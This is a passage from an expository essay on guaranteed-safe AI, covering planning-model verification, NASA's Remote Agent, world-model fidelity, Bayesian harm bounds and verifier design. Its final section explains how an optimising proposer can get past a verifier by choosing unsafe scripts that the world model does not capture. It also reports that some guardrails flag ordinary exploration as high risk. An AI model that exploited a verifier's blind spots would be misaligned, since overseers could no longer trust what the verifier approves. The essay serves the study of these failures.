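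The safety test also misses any violation caused by an effect that the modeller forgot to list, because it compares only the listed effects with the constraints. Later versions of PDDL again allowed general laws, in a restricted form called derived predicates.

The *qualification problem* concerns conditions that an action needs but the model does not list. To copy a file to tape, for example, an agent needs a tape in the drive with enough room, clean drive heads, a connected cable and power that stays on. Nobody can finish this list, and a planner that had to establish every condition could never copy the file, so modellers list the conditions they expect to matter and assume the others hold.

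### A valid plan that loses the file

Suppose the tape's catalogue lists paper.tex, so the model's start state includes the fact that the file is on tape, but the tape is unreadable. The planner finds a plan with one action, "rm paper.tex".

| Moment | In the model | On the computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | paper.tex is on disk and on tape, and the disk is too full | paper.tex is on disk, and the tape is unreadable |
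| After "rm paper.tex" | paper.tex is on tape, and disk use is below 90% | The paper is lost, and disk use is below 90% |

A plan validator correctly accepts this plan because both states in the model obey the file rule and the last one meets the goal. A machine-checked proof about the same model would also be correct.

The error could have entered in several ways. The catalogue may have been out of date, in which case the start state was wrong. The agent may have made the copy itself with dirty heads, in which case the archiving action lacked a precondition. Or the modeller may have used "on tape" to mean that the file was once written to the tape, while the user took it to mean that the file can be recovered. In that case, the paper is lost even though every fact in the model is true as the modeller intended it.

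The modeller can repair this by adding a fact, readable(f), and an action that reads a copy back and compares it with the original. If the rule requires a readable copy, the planner will put this test before the deletion. The repair does not cover other failures, such as the tape decaying a month later. More importantly, the plan, the rule and the model were all consistent with one another, so finding the original error required reading the tape.

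### Searching a model for mistakes

A model checker can find a different sort of error, where the model has consequences its author did not intend. It begins at the start state, applies every action whose preconditions hold, and does the same from each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a state that breaks a stated property, it reports the actions that led there. For example, it might report that an agent whose "rm" requires a backup can still overwrite paper.tex with "mv", provided the model's definition of "mv" includes destroying any file that already has the destination name.

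In 1998, John Penix, Charles Pecheur and Klaus Havelund compared three model checkers, Spin, SMV and Murphi, on this kind of task. They showed that these programs can determine whether a planning model allows a plan that meets given goals. The number of states soon becomes a problem. If each file can be on disk or not and on tape or not, eleven files give about four million states, and twenty give about a trillion. Soon after the 1999 flight described below, Pecheur wrote in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that the tools of that time could handle several million states. Tools that process whole sets of states at once could handle more, though not on every system. He added that preparing for the check took more work than the check itself, because somebody first had to translate the software into the model checker's language and remove enough detail to make it checkable.

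A model checker can also raise false alarms, because it explores sequences that no planner would produce. For example, it may report that the agent can reach its goal of bringing disk use below 90% and then wipe the tape, even though a planner would have stopped at the goal. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) therefore includes the planning goal in the check, so that the model checker reports only sequences that a sound planner could return.

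A tester can mistakenly trust a property that holds for the wrong reason. For example, "Whenever the agent deletes a file, a copy is on tape" is true of a model in which a typing error prevents every deletion. The tester can detect this by asking the planner for a plan that deletes a file. If the planner finds none, the property holds only because the model allows no deletions.

None of these methods compares the model with the world, but an engineer can do so by replaying records of past runs. At each step, the model should allow the action that succeeded and predict the state that followed. If free tape space fell by 2 gigabytes after a recorded copy and the model predicts no change, the model is missing an effect. Replay covers only the situations in the records, so it would reveal the unreadable tape only if somebody had tried to restore a file from it.

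### How NASA tested the Remote Agent's model

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent became the first AI agent to control a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1. Operators normally wrote detailed sequences of timed commands and checked them against all known constraints. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation, and made its own plans on board.

It had four parts. A mission manager picked the goals for the next stretch of the flight, and a planner turned them into a plan. An *executive* broke the plan down into commands for the ordinary flight software. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared the spacecraft's reported state with a model of its components to work out what had failed. The planning went beyond classical planning because activities had durations and could run in parallel. Most rules in the planning model had the form "if the plan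 contains activity A, it must also contain activity B, at a certain time relative to A".

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team looked for faults in the planner before it was used, since no person would see its plans before they were executed. The planner could fail by producing a wrong plan or by producing none in the time allowed. Ideally, the team would have proved that the model allows only plans that meet the requirements, but they thought this question was almost certainly undecidable in general, so they ran tests instead.

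To judge plans independently of the planning model, the team wrote a small set of requirements in logic, and spacecraft engineers reviewed an English version. A program checked every test plan against the logical version. It also checked each plan against the planning model's rules, to catch errors in the planner's search. Smith and colleagues concede that the requirements might have been incomplete or the English translation wrong.

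The planner had billions of possible inputs. The testers described them with 20 parameters, such as the starting time and the length of a turn, and picked a few values for each. In one set of tests, they changed one parameter at a time from a standard case known to work. In another, they combined values so that every possible pair of values occurred in at least one test. The table gives the number of defects each method found.

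| Kind of defect | Changing one parameter | Added by testing pairs | Found in other ways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interfaces | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Search engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The two test sets together found 88% of the known defects that led to a wrong plan or no plan, but only half of the defects in the interfaces and the search engine. Nobody knows how many defects remained. Smith and colleagues knew of no measure of how much of a planning model a set of tests exercises, and they called for one.

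A round of 289 test cases took about six working weeks, of which running the tests took half a day. The testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the test cases and tools, mostly because the model and its inputs kept changing, and a week and a half reviewing results.

Some faults came from wrong assumptions about the spacecraft. The testers had assumed that it would never take more than 20 minutes to turn, but real turns could take over an hour. Another fault appeared only with particular combinations of the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. Tests covering pairs of values could not reliably find this fault, and the team found it by chance.

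Late changes caused more trouble. A couple of months before the flight, the project shortened the planned experiment from six days to two. With less slack between activities, the planner had to undo and revise more of its choices, and it sometimes ran out of time. The team identified 25 moments when the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests around them. The tests found two more bugs and showed that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5% of possible starting times. The team prepared a procedure for that case.

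The Remote Agent team also left some known bugs in place, because it was often safer to choose inputs that would not trigger them than to fix them. From January 1999, a board had to approve every correction, because a correction changes software that has already passed its tests. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the board received 66 requests and rejected 18, including six of the last ten.

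### What happened in flight

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. Data from the spacecraft soon showed that the planner was searching in a different order than it had in ground tests. Its file of asteroid goals differed from the version on the ground, so it was correctly solving a slightly different problem.

The team had arranged some simulated failures, which looked real to Remote Agent. In one, the camera's switch was stuck on. The plan failed because it required the camera to be off, so the planner made a new one that left the camera on. The spacecraft took its pictures and started its ion engine.

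Around seven on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the engine when it should have. Remote Agent's executive was stuck, though the spacecraft was healthy. The team used low-level commands to collect information and then ended the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives complete.

By late afternoon, they had found the fault in the executive's code. Two of the executive's tasks exchanged signals, and each acted when it received one from the other. One task compared the number of signals so far with the number at its last check, and if there was no new signal, it slept until the next one. In flight, a signal arrived after the comparison but before the task fell asleep. The task missed the signal, and the other task was waiting for an answer before sending anything more, so the two were in *deadlock*, each waiting for the other. The programmers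 could have prevented this by putting the comparison and the sleep in a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

According to Nayak and colleagues, the same two tasks had gone through this race condition thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. Pecheur explains that such tests prove little because small differences in timing can change the order in which concurrent tasks carry out their steps. Software that passes a test may therefore fail the same test the next day.

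The team wrote a correction, but the project did not send it to the spacecraft because there had been too little time to test it. Instead, the team designed and tested a new six-hour experiment overnight, with a procedure in case the deadlock recurred, and ran it on Friday. This time, supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, and Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up. As a result, its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch did no harm, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

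### What the earlier formal analysis had covered

Two years before the flight, a NASA group had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they analysed some of the executive's core services with Spin in April and May 1997. They spent twelve person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line description. The checking took about one more week, and a single run of Spin took at most 20 seconds.

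Havelund and colleagues checked whether a task always releases everything it has reserved before it ends, and whether it ends if a condition it relies on stops being true. The analysis exposed five errors, which the developers acknowledged that tests would probably not have found. In one case, a signal could arrive between a comparison and a sleep, so the researchers recommended a critical section.

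The analysis did not prevent the deadlock because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended. The group had also set out to evaluate the method, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and did not have the resources to analyse the whole executive. They used their judgement to simplify the code they did analyse, and did not prove that the shorter description preserved every error.

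After the flight, the group tested whether their tools could have caught the deadlock. They received the code on a Friday, without being told where the fault was. Some members read it and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a model of those lines, and by Sunday morning their tool had reported the deadlock. The group's prior knowledge weakens this evidence. They knew that a serious fault existed and that it involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

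The deadlock therefore lay outside the planning model. Smith and colleagues report that the planner showed no faults during the flight. A better model or a stricter plan validator would not have prevented the deadlock, because the plan was correct and the program executing it had stopped. Friday's mismatch is more like the unreadable tape, because the agent was acting on a wrong record of the world.

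### Planning with weaker assumptions

Planning researchers have since dropped most of the assumptions in Weld and Etzioni's paper, and each change affects what a planner can guarantee.

If an action can have several outcomes, the model can list them all. Copying paper.tex produces either a good copy or a bad one, and the plan has a branch for each. A planner can still guarantee that the file rule holds in every state on every branch. It is harder to guarantee that the agent reaches its goal. A plan that retries each failed copy succeeds only if copying eventually works. Both guarantees also depend on a complete list of outcomes. If the model omits the possibility that a copy passes its test but becomes unreadable a week later, the agent can still lose the file.

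An agent may also not know the start state. The planner then works with the set of all states that fit what the agent knows, and it permits an action only if the action is safe in every one of them. If the tape might be unreadable, the agent may not delete paper.tex until it has read the copy back. The rule holds whichever possible state is the real one, provided the real state was in the set at the beginning and the tape drive reports correctly. This makes the search larger. If the agent does not know whether each of 20 copies is readable, there are more than a million possible states.

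*Execution monitoring* compares what happens with what the model predicted. If the two differ, the agent stops and makes a new plan from the state it observes, which is called *replanning*. Each new plan is valid from its starting point, but nothing guarantees the sequence of plans as a whole, because an unexpected outcome may already have done damage or left the agent with no safe way to continue. For the disk agent, a monitor protects the file only if it checks the tape after the copying and before the deletion, because a later check can only detect the loss.

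Replanning can also weaken dont-disturb constraints, which protect whatever was true when a plan starts. If the model is right, a file kept safe by the first plan is still intact when the second begins, so it remains protected. But if an unexpected event destroys the file between the two plans, the new start state records it as lost, and the second plan can satisfy the constraint without trying to recover it. The agent should therefore keep the original start state for comparison.

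Remote Agent could replan safely because its executive put the spacecraft into an idle state when a plan failed beyond repair. The spacecraft could stay in that state indefinitely without harm, which gave the planner time to work, typically one to four hours. If Remote Agent misbehaved, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault protection could switch it off. An agent halfway through rearranging a shared disk may have no safe idle state, because colleagues keep saving files while it plans. Researchers have also assigned probabilities to the possible outcomes, which leads to a different kind of guarantee.

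### Models that programs learn or write

Roni Stern and Brendan Juba showed in 2017 how a program can learn a planning model from records of successful runs without producing a plan that fails. If the records don't settle whether an action needs a condition, their method assumes it does. Suppose the records contain three successful copies to tape, all made with a tape in the drive and the printer on. The learned model requires both conditions, because the records don't show that copying works without either one. If a fourth record shows a successful copy with the printer off, the learner drops the printer requirement.

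The resulting plans work even if the learner misses some of an action's effects. Any fact that copying needs must have been true before every successful copy, so the learner has kept it as a precondition. If copying makes a fact true but the records never show the change, that fact must also have been true before every recorded copy, so the learner has made it a precondition too. The planner will then use the action only when the fact is already true, so the missing effect makes no difference. The same reasoning covers facts that an action makes false, if the learner also treats their negations, such as "the printer is off", as facts.

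The guarantee applies only if actions have fixed effects, their real preconditions are a plain list of facts with no "or", and the records show the whole relevant state without errors. The unreadable tape fails the last condition if no record mentions whether it can be read. "Safe" here means only that a plan will run and reach its goal. A plan that deletes paper.tex without a copy can be safe in this sense, so the user still needs the file rule.

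A cautious model also rules out plans that would work. After three records, the agent cannot copy anything while the printer is off. Stern and Juba analyse how the chance of missing a solvable problem falls as records accumulate, assuming that new problems resemble the recorded ones. As with the permission lists of Zhang and colleagues, the learner's errors reduce usefulness instead of reliability.

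A language model that writes PDDL from an ordinary description has no such bias towards caution and may omit a precondition as easily as add one. The obvious tests can miss the mistake. If the model leaves out that "mv" destroys an existing file of the same name, the PDDL is still valid and a planner can still solve problems with it. The planner may even solve more of them, because an action with a missing harmful effect conflicts with fewer rules. So the number of problems that a planner can solve with generated PDDL is poor evidence that the PDDL is right.

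The Remote Agent team's separate requirements would help here, provided they are independent of the planning model. A requirement that no file may disappear unless someone asked to delete it does not reveal the fault in "mv" if the checking program uses the faulty model's predictions. The tester has to run "mv" on a scratch disk and compare the files before and after. If the same language model writes the planning model, the requirements and the simulated disk for the test, all three may contain the same mistake.

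## What a guarantee is worth when the world model is uncertain

A planner's model of a disk may have only a dozen actions, and its author can try each one on a test machine. The world models in guaranteed-safe AI may also have to cover networks, staff and equipment, which nobody can test fully. The value of a guarantee therefore depends on *model fidelity*, the degree to which the model's predictions match what happens.

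### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | For the disk agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code | The agent has learned from records of past clean-ups |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network predicts the disk's state after each command |
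| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already trust | The generator should give enough credence to the maker's description of the tape drive |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, which experts have audited in full | An engineer has checked every command's effects and failure rates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A proof connects "the tape holds a copy" to the magnetisation of the tape |
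| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | The agent never issues "rm", whatever "rm" does |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, level 0 because nobody has stated the assumptions and level 5 because the guarantee doesn't need any. Few useful rules can reach level 5, since a rule about what happens to files, for example, fails in any world where every command wipes the disk.

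One system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 for sensors and something weaker for social behaviour. Level 5 for sensors presumably means that the guarantee would hold whatever the sensors report. They also concede that a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

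"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" predicts that hand-written models will reach level 4 or 5, which seems generous. Weld and Etzioni's description of "rm" covers a single world and comes with no proof that it accurately models the operating system, let alone physics. By the definitions above, it would reach level 3 at most, and only after an audit.

### A match for every real step

A *sound abstraction* is a simplified model that has a matching step for every step the real system can take. Let x be a real state and u an abstract one, let x ~ u mean that u describes x, and let an arrow stand for a possible step. The abstraction is sound if:

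if x ~ u and x → x′, then there is a u′ with u → u′ and x′ ~ u′

Under this condition, a proof about the model also holds for the world, because a run of the model matches each real run step by step. For example, if every abstract state describing a lost file counts as unsafe, and no run of the model reaches an unsafe state, then no real run can lose a file.

Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition for systems that involve chance. They write f for the real dynamics, g for the abstract dynamics and a for the relation between the two kinds of state, and they require:

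f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Every result of taking a real step and then simplifying must also be a possible result of simplifying first and then taking an abstract step.

For example, suppose a tape's real state is its free space in gigabytes, but the model has only two states, "room" and "full". Copying a one-gigabyte file leaves room if 500 gigabytes were free and fills the tape if only one was. Both cases start as "room" in the model, so a sound model has to allow both outcomes. If the modeller includes only the first, the abstraction is unsound, and a proof that the agent never runs out of tape guarantees nothing about the real tape. The sound version is less precise, since it also allows an empty 500-gigabyte tape to be full after a one-gigabyte file is copied.

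### One abstract problem for many disks

Planning researchers proved a result of this kind before the 2024 paper. In *Generalized Planning* (2017), Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues look for a single policy that solves a class of problems. In their example, a counter X starts above zero, and the agent must bring it to zero by raising or lowering it by one at a time. The agent can observe only whether X is zero. For the disk agent, X might be the number of old files it still has to archive and delete.

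The abstract problem has two states, X > 0 and X = 0. It contains every step that any problem in the class allows, so lowering X when X > 0 can lead to either state. The obvious policy of lowering X whenever it is above zero works in every concrete problem but fails in the abstract one, because the model allows a run in which the agent lowers X forever without reaching zero.

The model no longer captures the fact that a number that keeps falling must eventually reach zero. Bonet and colleagues restore this fact about whole runs as a trajectory constraint: if the agent lowers X infinitely often and raises it only finitely often, then X is zero infinitely often. They prove that if a policy reaches the goal on every abstract run that obeys the constraint, it also solves every concrete problem whose runs all obey the constraint. The same policy therefore works regardless of the number of files.

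A trajectory constraint here is an assumption about what the world will do, so it can be false, unlike a trajectory constraint in PDDL3, which specifies what the user demands of a plan. Bonet and colleagues describe a faulty problem in which the action that should lower X raises it whenever X is 5. The abstraction looks the same as it would without the fault, but the policy never finishes. A disk agent would have the same problem if another program kept restoring the files the agent deleted.

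Rules such as "never lose a file" don't need these extra constraints, because a file is lost at a particular step and a sound model contains a matching step. The constraints matter for proving that the agent eventually finishes its job. A modeller who is unsure of a constraint can leave it out without risking a lost file, though the clean-up may not finish.

However, Bonet and colleagues' abstraction is sound because they derive it from problems that already have exact descriptions. Nobody has an exact description of an office, its staff and its tape drives from which to derive a sound abstraction.

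### Errors that add up

If nobody can prove that a model is sound, people can try to estimate how often it is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened so far, the model is wrong with probability at most ε. The chance that it is right for n steps in a row is then at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A policy that provably obeys the rule in the model therefore obeys it in the world with at least this probability.

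| Error rate per step (ε) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time supports a guarantee of only 37% over 1,000 steps. To raise the guarantee to 99%, the error rate per step, ε, has to be about 0.00001. The probabilistic file rule requires a probability of 0.9999 over a year, so if the agent takes 100 steps a day, the model can be wrong at most about once in 365 million steps.

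Without the condition "whatever has happened so far", ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step. Errors may then become more likely after certain histories, and the safe bound is 1 − nε, which is zero for ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps.

The true probability can also be much better than the bound, because many errors do not cause file loss and errors often cluster. If one tape drive in 1,000 differs from its description, the agents working with the other 999 never encounter the error.

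Verifying the agent for shorter periods doesn't help by itself. Ten periods of 100 steps, each with a bound of about 0.90, give the same overall bound of 0.37 as one period of 1,000 steps. Shorter periods help only if someone compares the model with the world between them and corrects the model.

To use the bound, people need to know ε. One way to estimate it is to run the model alongside the real system and count the model's mistakes. After N independent steps without a mistake, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that ε is below 3/N. Showing that ε is below 0.00001 therefore takes about 300,000 such steps, or eight years at 100 steps a day. The yearly file rule would take more than a billion steps. Logs from thousands of computers could supply that many, provided the computers are similar.

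That proviso is the weak point. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. They give this as a reason not to rely on tests of AI systems, but it applies equally to an ε estimated from tests of a world model. They also advise assuming that conditions will change, because powerful AI is likely to create new situations. An estimate of ε can be credible for a tape drive, but it is little more than a guess for an office full of people.

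### People as sets of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose a less precise world model that lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, without specifying how likely each one is. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for all of them.

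For a colleague who shares the disk, the set of possible actions might contain saving a file, opening one, printing one and doing nothing. The verifier checks whether any order of these actions could cause a problem, which doesn't require an estimate of how often she does each one. It might find that she could save a new version of paper.tex after the agent copies it and before the agent deletes it, so the agent would have to lock the file before copying it.

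It is hard to decide which of her actions belong in the set. The model is unsound if the set leaves out something she really does. But if the set contains everything she could physically do, it includes wiping the backup tapes, and the agent can then never delete a file it has archived, because she might wipe the tape afterwards. The set would also include her deleting paper.tex, so the rule has to count only the losses the agent causes.

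### The price of caution

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove in general terms that this price is unavoidable. They consider a guard that has to accept or refuse an action on the basis of what it can observe. Let R be the set of worlds that the guard takes into account. The most permissive guard that is still sound accepts an action after an observation o exactly when:

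the action is acceptable in every world in R that would produce o

Adding worlds to R adds cases that must pass this test, so it can turn an acceptance into a refusal but never the reverse. A guard can accept exactly the acceptable cases only if worlds it cannot distinguish always require the same decision.

The running example is an app that helps a woman renew her passport. The app checks her form and finds it ready, but she may have edited the form since, and nothing has recorded the edit. The guard cannot distinguish the world with the edit from the one without it, so it has to refuse in both. A service that reports edits would help, but more computation would not.

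For the disk agent, suppose the request is to delete paper.tex and the tape catalogue lists a copy.

| Worlds the guard considers | It sees only the catalogue | It also reads the copy back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tape is readable | Accept | Accept |
| The tape may also be unreadable | Refuse | Accept if the reading succeeds |
| A colleague may also wipe the tape tonight | Refuse | Refuse |

Reading the tape removes the first doubt but not the second, because no observation today can settle what the colleague will do tonight. The guard now blocks the deletion of any file that relies on a tape. If somebody adds worlds in which an operating system fault makes any command corrupt the disk, the guard has to block every command. The agent is then sound but useless, because it can't free any space on the full disk.

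Listing known dangers does not solve the problem. Franco and Gershenson prove that no finite blacklist can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one, because there are infinitely many of them. It is better to change the world so that fewer cases are possible. If the backup tapes are in a locked cabinet, for example, the user can justifiably exclude the case where the colleague wipes them. This requires a key and takes away some of the colleague's freedom.

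### Giving more weight to plausible worlds

A set of possible worlds counts likely and far-fetched worlds equally, whereas a Bayesian approach weighs each world by the evidence. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions could hide the danger if the right member is in the minority. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but the members are not equally credible. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

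Each theory τ starts with a *prior*, a probability that it has before any data arrive. The data D turn this into a *posterior*, P(τ | D), which is proportional to the prior times the probability that τ gives to the data. The cautious theory is the one with the largest value of:

P(τ | D) × P(harm | τ)

The guard takes that theory's probability of harm as its upper bound and rejects the action if the bound is too high.

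Suppose the disk agent plans to copy a file to tape and delete the original without reading the copy back. There are three theories about the drive.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of losing the file | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drive is clean | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| The heads are dirty | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| The drive is dead | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The dirty heads have the largest product, so the bound is 0.2. The average over the theories would have been about 0.03, and the worst case is 1.

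The proof is short. Write τ* for the true theory and τ̃ for the cautious one. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. Then:

P(τ̃ | D) × P(harm | τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) × P(harm | τ*) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) × P(harm | τ*)

The first inequality holds because the cautious theory has the largest product, and the second because the true theory has the largest posterior. Dividing by P(τ̃ | D) shows that the cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

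If the user makes test copies and reads each one back, the first success rules out the dead drive. After 24 successes in a row, the clean drive has the largest product, and the bound drops from 0.2 to 0.0001. The agent may then go ahead, which the guard with the full set of worlds would never have allowed. But a drive with dirty heads also produces 24 good copies in a row about once in 200 attempts, and in that case the bound would be 2,000 times too low. Bengio and colleagues say that bounds of this kind hold only with some probability, and that raising this probability generally makes the bounds looser.

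The result also assumes that the list of theories is countable and includes the true theory, with a prior above zero. If no theory includes a colleague who wipes tapes, no number of test copies will reveal that risk. The simpler of the two cases also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which would not be true of a drive that slowly wears out. The proof shows only that the bound holds from some point on, and does not identify that point. Finally, the posteriors have to be computed, and for any rich set of theories a neural network can only approximate them.

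In exchange, the developer does not have to write down a safety constraint, because the system can learn what counts as harm if it is given data about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave supplying that data to future work.

Several of the same researchers have since worked on the predictor itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learns to approximate a posterior over statements in ordinary language. A guardrail compares the predicted harm of an answer or action with that of staying silent, and withholds the answer or action if the difference in log-odds is too large. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Going from a risk of one in a million to one in 10,000 raises them by 4.6, while going from 2% to 3% raises them by 0.4. The guardrail can therefore block an action that multiplies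 a tiny risk, even if the risk remains small.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. It does not cover errors caused by a lack of data or computing power. They also state that safety is relative to the posterior, not to the true state of the world, so even a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. The quality of the evidence therefore remains an open question, as it was in 2024.

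### Learned world models in 2026

Recent work suggests that learned world models are far from supporting such guarantees. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe. Errors accumulate when a model predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions. A model can also be good enough for its task and still omit information needed for safety, because two situations may have the same expected reward but differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe. For instance, a model that has learned to predict free disk space need not represent whether a file has a backup.

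For some learned models, researchers can now measure how far the abstraction departs from the real environment. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Florent Delgrange notes that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the data will not change or that the agent has explored everything. He describes a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and whose model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, although forklifts drive there. He proposes that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data about it.

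It is better to think of ε as varying across the model than as a single figure for all of it. The disk agent might have thousands of records of copying text files to tape and none of copying from a network drive. A guarantee could then cover copying to tape and leave copying from the network drive to a person. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda, however, and he acknowledges that existing methods with comparable guarantees need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments.

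Developers have also built guardrails without such a certificate, in which a language model predicts the consequences of an agent's next action. *SafePred* (2026) tested one on agents that operate a computer. Results improved clearly when capable commercial models made the predictions, but open-weight models without extra training often classified reasonable exploration as high risk, which made the guardrail's guidance less useful. This extra caution did not make the guardrail sound, because it came from poor predictions rather than from considering a complete set of possible worlds.

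*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares guards that rely on predictions to different degrees. More reliance did not steadily improve safety. Strict use of the predictions sometimes protected the agent, but the benefit varied between models and environments. Strict use could also reduce the number of tasks completed, and it required much more computing power. The paper also scores seven prediction models against recorded runs, separately from the agents' behaviour. An estimate of ε would have to start from measurements like these scores.

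### Has the difficulty only moved?

The main objection is that developers who claim their system is safe relative to a world model must still convince others that the model matches the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather developers spent the time on *threat modelling*, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing, case by case, why it would or would not.

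He is right about where the difficulty ends up, but moving a problem can still make it easier. An engineer can check a model of a processor once and then use it for thousands of proofs, which was worth doing for the Signal code. Threat modelling also depends on beliefs about the world, but less formally. Its advantage is that it does not produce a figure such as 0.9999 that readers may overinterpret.

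His example for the opposite case is a proposal to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. He estimates that this would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The objection is strong against that specification, but Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a near-term application in which a machine provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The objection is weaker there because comparing a sequence with a list requires no model of the human body. This narrower rule is easier to model, but it gives no protection against a pathogen missing from the list.

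Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. This works for uncertainty that people have recognised and can express, such as a tape drive's failure rate. But a probability distribution won't include an effect nobody has thought of, and allowing for everything leads to the agent that refuses every command.

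They also argue that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is the weakest of the three arguments. A safety guarantee has to cover every way a system could cause harm, but the system needs only one plan that works. Its success with that plan shows that it can predict the effects the plan depends on, but not that people could write those predictions down or that anyone can predict all the side effects. Much serious harm also needs no elaborate plan, such as the user's loss of paper.tex.

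Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and planning offers some support for it. Weld and Etzioni listed their assumptions in 1994, so later researchers could replace them one at a time. But approaches can differ greatly in how much they assume. A user who makes the backup tapes physically read-only relies on one small assumption about a switch, while a proof about the whole office relies on thousands. Writing these assumptions down helps critics find the false ones, but it does not make the assumptions more likely to be true.

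## When the system that proposes actions knows more than the model

A classical planner has no information beyond its planning model. If the model leaves out a nightly job that overwrites one of the backup tapes, the planner has no basis for avoiding or choosing that tape. Two plans that differ only in which tape they use are equally good in the model, so the planner's choice depends on the order of its search, and any file lost as a result is lost by accident.

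In guaranteed-safe AI, the proposer may be a neural network trained on manuals, logs and conversations, with far more information about real computers than any world model contains. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design, a verifier must approve every output before it takes effect. But the proposer can use facts missing from the world model, which the verifier ignores, to choose among the outputs that pass.

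### Ten bad scripts among 10,000

Suppose 10,000 clean-up scripts satisfy the backup rule in the world model. Ten of them copy the user's files to the tape already in the drive, which the nightly job will overwrite. The model includes neither the nightly job nor which tape is in the drive, so the verifier accepts all 10,000. A script drawn at random loses files with probability 0.001.

Now suppose that the developers trained the proposer to write scripts that finish quickly on real machines. Changing tapes takes several minutes, so the ten scripts that use the loaded tape are the fastest. If the proposer learns this, it will submit one of the ten every time, and the user will lose files every time. This can happen whenever the proposer's objective favours those ten scripts for a reason that the model leaves out, even if the proposer has no hostile goal and no information about the nightly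 job.

A weaker proposer might draw scripts at random and submit the fastest. The probability that n draws include at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Scripts compared | Probability of losing files |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | over 0.9999 |

The model, the rule and the verifier are the same in every row. Only the amount of searching changes.

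### Error rates measured on ordinary behaviour

This invalidates the per-step error bound if people estimate the error rate ε from ordinary behaviour. Technicians who watched randomly chosen clean-ups would see about one loss in 1,000 and set ε to 0.001. The formula is still correct, but the proposer's choices raise the real error rate to 1.

A measured rate can still be useful if the proposer does not depart too far from ordinary behaviour. Let μ(x) be the probability that ordinary behaviour produces output x, and π(x) the probability that the proposer submits it. If π(x) ≤ c × μ(x) for every x, then:

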